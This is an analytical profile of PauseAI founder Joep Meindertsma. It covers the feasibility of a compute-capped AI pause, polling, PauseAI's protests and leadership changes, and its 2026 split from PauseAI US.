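At the threefold rate, it would take under eight months before a model trained within a fixed cap of 10²⁵ could match GPT-4. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses that rate and concludes that monitors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. More recent estimates tend to be higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two to six times a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) centrally estimates about six. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for ten or more, but warns that changing the assumptions can shift some estimates nearly tenfold.

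GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, a little over four years ago. If an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then by the four-year figures a month-long run to match GPT-4 would now need about 240 chips at the threefold rate and about 15 at the sixfold rate. Fifteen chips would fit in a cupboard, so inspectors would have a harder time finding them than 25,000 chips in a data centre.

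This also undermines PauseAI's claim that groups without a state behind them would need at least a decade to secretly catch up with the large companies. Ten years at the threefold rate would cut the necessary computing about 59,000-fold. A pause would presumably slow this, since fewer people would work on large models. But catching up is easier than leading, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing needed to reach a level others have already reached falls about sixtyfold a year.

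Barten and Meindertsma had seen the problem and wanted regulators to correct the cap for efficiency. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* also calls for a procedure to lower it. But PauseAI kept the cap at 10²⁵ in both its 2024 and 2025 proposals, with no schedule for reducing it. It relies instead on a separate limit on abilities. In 2025 it changed that limit from GPT-4's level to a score of 86 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. However, Meindertsma had argued for a cap on size on the grounds that nobody can tell before training which abilities a model will have. A training cap also doesn't cover methods that improve a finished model by giving it more computing time to work out an answer.

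For the longer term, PauseAI suggests restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and enforcing this the way governments enforce bans on child sexual abuse material. Barnett objected that this would require worldwide monitoring and policing of what people usually regard as free speech. The restriction might also fail to prevent most efficiency gains, since Epoch AI suspects that these come from better training data.

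PauseAI's other long-term measure is to limit improvements in hardware. Belrose showed why a pause needs this. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Lifting the pause would let developers use all that extra power at once, and AI abilities might jump too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes. PauseAI calls this "a serious concern" and says it supports pausing hardware gains too. But its formal proposal only asks governments to consider doing so, and limits would be hard to win because games, phones and scientific research also depend on better chips.

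### Precedents

*The Feasibility of a Pause* lists eight treaties and institutions as evidence that countries can agree to restrain a technology. Its best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. All 197 countries joined it, and by PauseAI's figures it cut emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals by more than 99 percent. Like AI chips, these chemicals came from a few companies, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. But the manufacturers could sell substitutes, scientists had measured the damage, and no government expected the chemicals to give it a decisive military advantage.

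The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is closer in one respect, because countries agreed to it before armies had used such weapons on any scale. But they gave up very little, since soldiers had other ways to disable an enemy and could still use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. Belrose objected to the chemical weapons precedent on similar grounds, arguing that advanced AI would be so much more useful in war that countries would race for it, as they did for the atomic bomb.

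Nuclear weapons are probably the fairest comparison. Control of materials and regular inspections have slowed their spread, but several countries built bombs anyway. The powers that already had nuclear weapons kept them, whereas a pause would require those leading AI development to stop.

### What the public wants

Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that about 70 percent of the public supported slowing AI down and 60 percent supported banning superintelligence. He added that a survey the week before had found three-to-one support for a treaty with such a ban. He named no pollsters. The interview came out in April 2024, but he said the March 2023 letter was "about nine months ago", so the surveys probably date from 2023.

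PauseAI says that almost 70 percent support a pause. The figure is close to the result of a YouGov poll from April 2023, in which 69 percent of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. That is a much milder measure than an indefinite halt. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked that year about "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems", 51 percent were in favour.

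In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults about limits closer to Meindertsma's policy. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should not be developed at all. The institute campaigns for such limits, but the result is in line with the earlier figures. Greenberg doubted that these opinions matter much to politicians, because voters' day-to-day concerns are health care and schools. Meindertsma thought Greenberg was probably right.

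### The calls for limits in 2026

In 2026 several of the most powerful people in AI and politics adopted parts of his argument, but none of them proposed the pause he wanted.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported slowing AI development and asked the American government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could hold safety talks. Meindertsma, by contrast, wants governments to forbid the training, but Amodei's request supports his view that companies cannot easily stop by themselves. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

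On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Like Meindertsma, they put the burden of proof on the developer. But Meindertsma wanted governments to impose a single halt at about GPT-4's level, while the laboratories would set these limits themselves, starting above human ability and rising in steps.

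They also suggested measuring a model by how well it predicts text instead of by its training compute. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A cap on training compute has much the same weakness.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on the same day for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His planned "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Like Meindertsma's plan, it relies on governments and an international agreement, but it would not prohibit any training run. Barten and Meindertsma wanted Britain to ban such training first and then seek a treaty, while Burnham has indicated that international principles should come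 before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

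## From spokesman to board chair, June 2023 to December 2026

In 2023, journalists writing about PauseAI went to Meindertsma. Khatsenkova interviewed him for Euronews in June, and Meaker profiled the group for WIRED. According to press reports, he also met officials from the Dutch parliament and the European Commission. This was quick progress for a campaign that began with five people on a pavement, though neither institution adopted a pause.

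In November PauseAI protested outside Bletchley Park, where the British government was holding the first international summit on AI safety. The governments there signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Meindertsma later told WIRED that this was a small first step and that the world needed "binding international treaties". The following February, protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, partly because the company had changed a policy that banned military use of its models.

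On 13 May 2024, about a week before the next summit opened in Seoul, PauseAI's supporters protested in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and Australia. Meindertsma said that the people attending the summit were "the only ones who have the power to stop this race". Some protesters in San Francisco addressed their placards to OpenAI's staff instead, telling them to quit their jobs.

These protests took place in many countries, but each was small. A few weeks earlier, Meindertsma had told Clearer Thinking that the largest so far had drawn perhaps 20 people. Many of them were software or AI engineers, and he wanted a more varied crowd.

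### How he expects protest to work

Meindertsma's aim for a protest, as with the first one in Brussels, is press coverage that gets people talking. PauseAI therefore chooses places that help tell a story, such as a company's office, a parliament or the venue of a relevant event. Meindertsma does not expect a protest to put direct pressure on a company.

Meindertsma thought most coverage had been fair. Many journalists seemed worried about AI but kept a distance from what they heard, which he supposed they needed for their sanity. A bigger problem was that the story would get boring. The first protests had been news because nobody else was holding them, but the press almost ignored several later ones. By the spring of 2024 PauseAI was concentrating on recruitment, and protests were only a small part of its work.

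By his own account, most people already favoured slowing AI down but rarely thought about it. Protest would therefore have to make AI matter more to voters than other issues do, a step his theory leaves out. Press coverage alone may not achieve that.

### Why people look away

In the same interview, Meindertsma described several ways people dismiss the risk of extinction. Some call it science fiction. Others believe it but would rather not think about it. He had also heard people say that extinction wouldn't matter because everyone would be dead. He took this to be a way of coping, though he admitted that he didn't really understand it.

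He thinks people act differently only once they accept the danger emotionally, not just intellectually. His main evidence is that he himself had read about AI for years before it frightened him. When he asked Greenberg about this, Greenberg said his own worry was mostly abstract, with some anxiety. Meindertsma said he felt sadness instead.

Greenberg compared the problem to learning that a clothes shop sells goods made by exploited children. A customer can refuse to believe it, feel guilty but keep buying, or decide that the children would be worse off without the work. Customers can also switch to another shop, and some will. Someone who learns that AI could end humanity has no such obvious alternative.

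Meindertsma said Greenberg was exactly right, and that this was why PauseAI pairs the bad news with something to do, such as protesting, writing to representatives, designing posters or helping draft policy. He thought having something to do might make people more likely to believe the news.

Research on health campaigns partly supports the idea, since frightening warnings tend to work better when they also tell people how to protect themselves. But quitting makes a smoker safer, whereas one letter to a politician hardly changes anyone's chance of surviving a superintelligence. His account also risks treating disagreement as a psychological problem. Critics such as Clark Barrett and titotal gave reasons for their doubts, and offering them something to do would not address those reasons.

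Everything he suggested to listeners was lawful. He also rejects the label "doomer". It fits him poorly in one respect, because his campaign assumes people can still prevent the disaster. "Many people support a pause; we can actually do this," he said.

### Accelerationists and chief executives

The strongest hostility Meindertsma had met by then came from effective accelerationists, a loose group, mostly on Twitter, who want AI to advance faster. He said their main argument was that AI poses no catastrophic risk, and he called this view hopelessly naive. They also argued that everyone should have their own superintelligent AI, because this would spread power widely.

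He answered that such a world would be very unstable. One owner might use their AI to seize territory or disable the others, and he feared that only one superintelligence would remain. Greenberg agreed, unless people first learned to constrain the AIs extremely well. Their argument assumes that an attacker would usually defeat defenders with AIs of equal strength, and neither explained why. Meindertsma added that accelerationists who want to share power should also support a pause, because he did not expect the current race to distribute it well.

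He was gentler with the people running the AI labs. He guessed that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought "rather me than somebody else" and trusted themselves to build the technology more safely if someone was going to build it. He suspected they disagreed with him partly about whether a pause was feasible. Elon Musk had said he would press a button to pause AI if he had one, and then started another AI company because he had no such button. Meindertsma could "kind of" understand this, but wished such people would push much harder for a pause.

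Greenberg asked Meindertsma what he would say to Altman and Hassabis if they were listening. Meindertsma asked them to consider supporting a pause and said it was not too late. He also said that whoever runs an organisation that builds such an AI bears almost full responsibility if it goes wrong.

### Critics who share the worry

Some people who take the risks of AI seriously think PauseAI's protests do harm. In the online discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, one commenter accused it of copying the climate movement without understanding why that movement worked. The commenter argued that AI campaigners lack the scientific consensus that climate campaigners can point to, so blockading an AI company's office would only make the protesters look like caricatures. The commenter also warned against alliances with artists, environmentalists and others who oppose AI for their own reasons.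 Such a coalition might spend its effort on image generators, which have little to do with existential risk, or help the largest companies by burdening their smaller rivals.

Another commenter, Marcus, called the protests juvenile and said they made serious advocates look bad. He claimed that protesters had called Altman and Dario Amodei evil. When asked for evidence, he found a video of protesters chanting that OpenAI "sucks" and that Hassabis and Amodei were "reckless", and conceded he might have misremembered. A defender replied that "reckless" was tame for a protest chant, and that a successful movement for a pause could well include people shouting it.

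A third critic compared AI policy to professional football and PauseAI to an amateur who runs onto the pitch and makes the professionals waste energy working around him. Someone replied that none of these professionals was trying to score, because hardly anyone else was asking for a pause. This is PauseAI's best defence. Specialists who negotiate over safety tests may well find the chanting unhelpful, but they are pursuing a much smaller goal. However, this reply does not show that the chanting brings a pause any closer.

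### From volunteers to paid staff

In June 2025 PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside Google DeepMind's London office, and accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. It also ran its first training event for campaigners. That year it received money from the Future of Life Institute and advertised four paid jobs. At the time it had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries, and said its goal had not changed since "Joep founded PauseAI".

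PauseAI could point to some results, but how much it contributed to them is hard to establish. Its American volunteers were among those who asked senators to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban. The wide margin suggests that many others also opposed it. PauseAI also noted that, after the London protest, Google DeepMind mostly kept its safety commitments when it released its next model, Gemini 3.0. The timing fits Meindertsma's theory, but the company may have had other reasons.

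In early December 2025, PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* announced that Fournes would become chief executive of PauseAI Global, the Dutch foundation that coordinates the international movement. Fournes, a former machine learning engineer, took a sabbatical because the rapid progress of AI after 2022 worried him, and he joined PauseAI in November 2023. He then led its French chapter, whose protests had featured in about 30 French press articles. Many of his podcast appearances had drawn more than 100,000 views.

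The announcement makes a good case for Fournes but does not mention Meindertsma or give a reason for the change. Perhaps he wanted to spend more time on his software company, or thought that a growing organisation needed a full-time manager with media experience, but both explanations are guesses.

According to PauseAI, a paid executive team makes the decisions for PauseAI Global. The chief executive is responsible for strategy, governance, the budget and important outside relationships, while other members of the team run the chapters and communications. As chair of the board, Meindertsma therefore does not run the campaign day to day. He presumably oversees the people who do, and perhaps helps choose the chief executive. The other two board members are Otto Barten, his co-author on the TIME article, and Michiel van den Ingh, with whom he founded Argu. Both know him well, which probably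 makes the board easy to work with but less independent of him.

### From five protesters to 300

In late February 2026, protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and an organiser counted 500 over the day. It was the largest AI protest Britain had seen. The protest the previous June had drawn only a few dozen people.

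According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, attendance at protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown from five people in Brussels in May 2023 to about 130 by February 2026, and the London march drew more than that. But PauseAI organised the march jointly, with support from a group that campaigns against data centres. Its co-organiser was Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. The growth was also fragile because the British chapter had secured funding only until the end of June 2026.

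Many of the marchers had come for reasons other than extinction risk. Some talked about the water that data centres use, and a group of picture-book authors and illustrators feared that AI would replace them. Most of those the reporter asked had not followed that week's news about the AI companies. Meindertsma had wanted to reach this wider public in 2024, while PauseAI's critics had warned against such a mixed coalition. PauseAI's leaders still spoke about existential risk, and Fournes told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down. That much agreement is enough for a march, but a treaty would require them to agree on what to forbid, and an illustrator may care more about a small image generator than about the next frontier model.

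The march also bears out Meindertsma's point about novelty. The new alliance gave journalists a fresh story, three years after the first protest.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home with an incendiary weapon, and police arrested a suspect. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment. It disputed reports that the suspect was a PauseAI activist. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages there.

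Anyone can join the server, so membership is a weak connection to PauseAI. But Meindertsma had recommended that podcast listeners who wanted to help start by getting in touch with others there, and a movement that recruits so openly cannot vouch for everyone who joins. After the attack, PauseAI had more reason to care how its supporters talked about the people who build AI.

### The break with PauseAI US

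Holly Elmore founded and runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation. She and Meindertsma were once close allies. EA Forum's *PauseAI* page lists a post by the two of them and Joseph Miller, who now leads PauseAI UK, about an international protest. PauseAI has described the American group as part of its network.

By 2026 PauseAI Global was distancing itself from PauseAI US. Da Rui and Fournes wrote at the start of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that they were not writing about PauseAI US, which had different leaders and a different approach. One reader argued that this was inadequate because the two organisations had developed together, and that PauseAI Global should say more about PauseAI US when asking for money.

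PauseAI broke openly with the leadership of PauseAI US around the beginning of September 2026, when its chief executive emailed supporters to say that PauseAI "officially disendorses" that leadership. He cited the leadership's conduct towards people in the AI industry. PauseAI accepts criticism of harmful actions but condemns attacks on anyone's character, which it considers contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. He added that the movement would not win by vilifying people it was trying to bring to the table.

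This followed from PauseAI's view, argued in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, that many people in AI companies feel trapped in a race they cannot stop. Fournes and many of PauseAI's staff and volunteers had once worked in technology, so they had reason to think that such people could change sides.

Elmore thinks that politeness has failed. By one reader's summary, she argues that AI is an emergency and that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, whereas an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and public condemnation also attracts donations and recruits. She wrote in June 2026 that it was wrong to work for AI companies or to defend them, and that there was "no 'right' way" to deliver this criticism. She had also argued for Nuremberg-style trials of AI developers. Some readers took this as a call for state violence, while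 others replied that societies use criminal trials instead of violence.

The break divided people who agree that AI is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought PauseAI had legitimate reasons to cut ties, though he did not endorse every reason in the email. Other critics found it absurd to treat attacks on character as a kind of violence. A campaign against AI companies has to be able to ask, for instance, whether Altman keeps his promises, which is partly a question of character.

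One commenter suggested that organisations should stick to facts they can check, such as a broken promise, and leave judgements of character to individuals. This is a better rule than the one in the email, because PauseAI can document what a company did but can't know an executive's motives, and its members disagree about them.

The shared name also caused practical problems. One person had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they thought the whole movement approved of Elmore's methods. Another commenter reported that a large funder had refused to support PauseAI because the funder would not pay for advocacy or anything resembling a call for violence. The commenter also wrote that big funders and their political allies had become very angry with PauseAI, in substantial part because of PauseAI US. If this one person's account is right, money may also have been a motive for the break.

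Meindertsma's part in this is unclear. One commenter named him as the person who opposed Elmore's approach, but cited nothing he had said. In his 2024 appeal to Altman and Hassabis, he held them responsible for their actions but did not call them bad people, which is closer to the email's position than to Elmore's.

### His public voice since 2025

Meindertsma's most substantial public statement of these two years is probably his July 2025 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter. It opens with his complaint that American politicians discuss fake news, job losses, scams and cyberattacks but rarely the risk of extinction. He is applying his theory of denial to Congress, although politicians may also prefer to discuss risks that their voters already ask about.

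By 2026 other people were speaking for the movement. Fournes and the organising director, Irina Tavera, addressed the crowd in London. PauseAI reports that Fournes and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned Members of the European Parliament about superintelligence. After the attack on Altman's home, Fortune illustrated Goldman's article about the protest groups with a photograph of Elmore.

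In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. McKay (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* that Amodei proposed three steps, none of which would slow development much by itself. Still, the head of a leading laboratory was now publicly asking for something close to what Meindertsma had begged Altman and Hassabis to support two years earlier.

In December 2026 Meindertsma was still chair of PauseAI's board, but he does not seem to have commented publicly on Amodei's call. *Techexperts cynisch over AI-pauze Anthropic*, from the Dutch public broadcaster NPO Radio 1, featured two professors instead. Rob van den Hoven van Genderen distrusted the companies and expected China to stay out of any treaty. Lode Lauwaert favoured a pause and was fairly hopeful about a global agreement, because countries had rejected human cloning before any scandal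 occurred. Meindertsma had been making much the same argument from precedent since 2023, but even in the Netherlands he was no longer the obvious person to ask.
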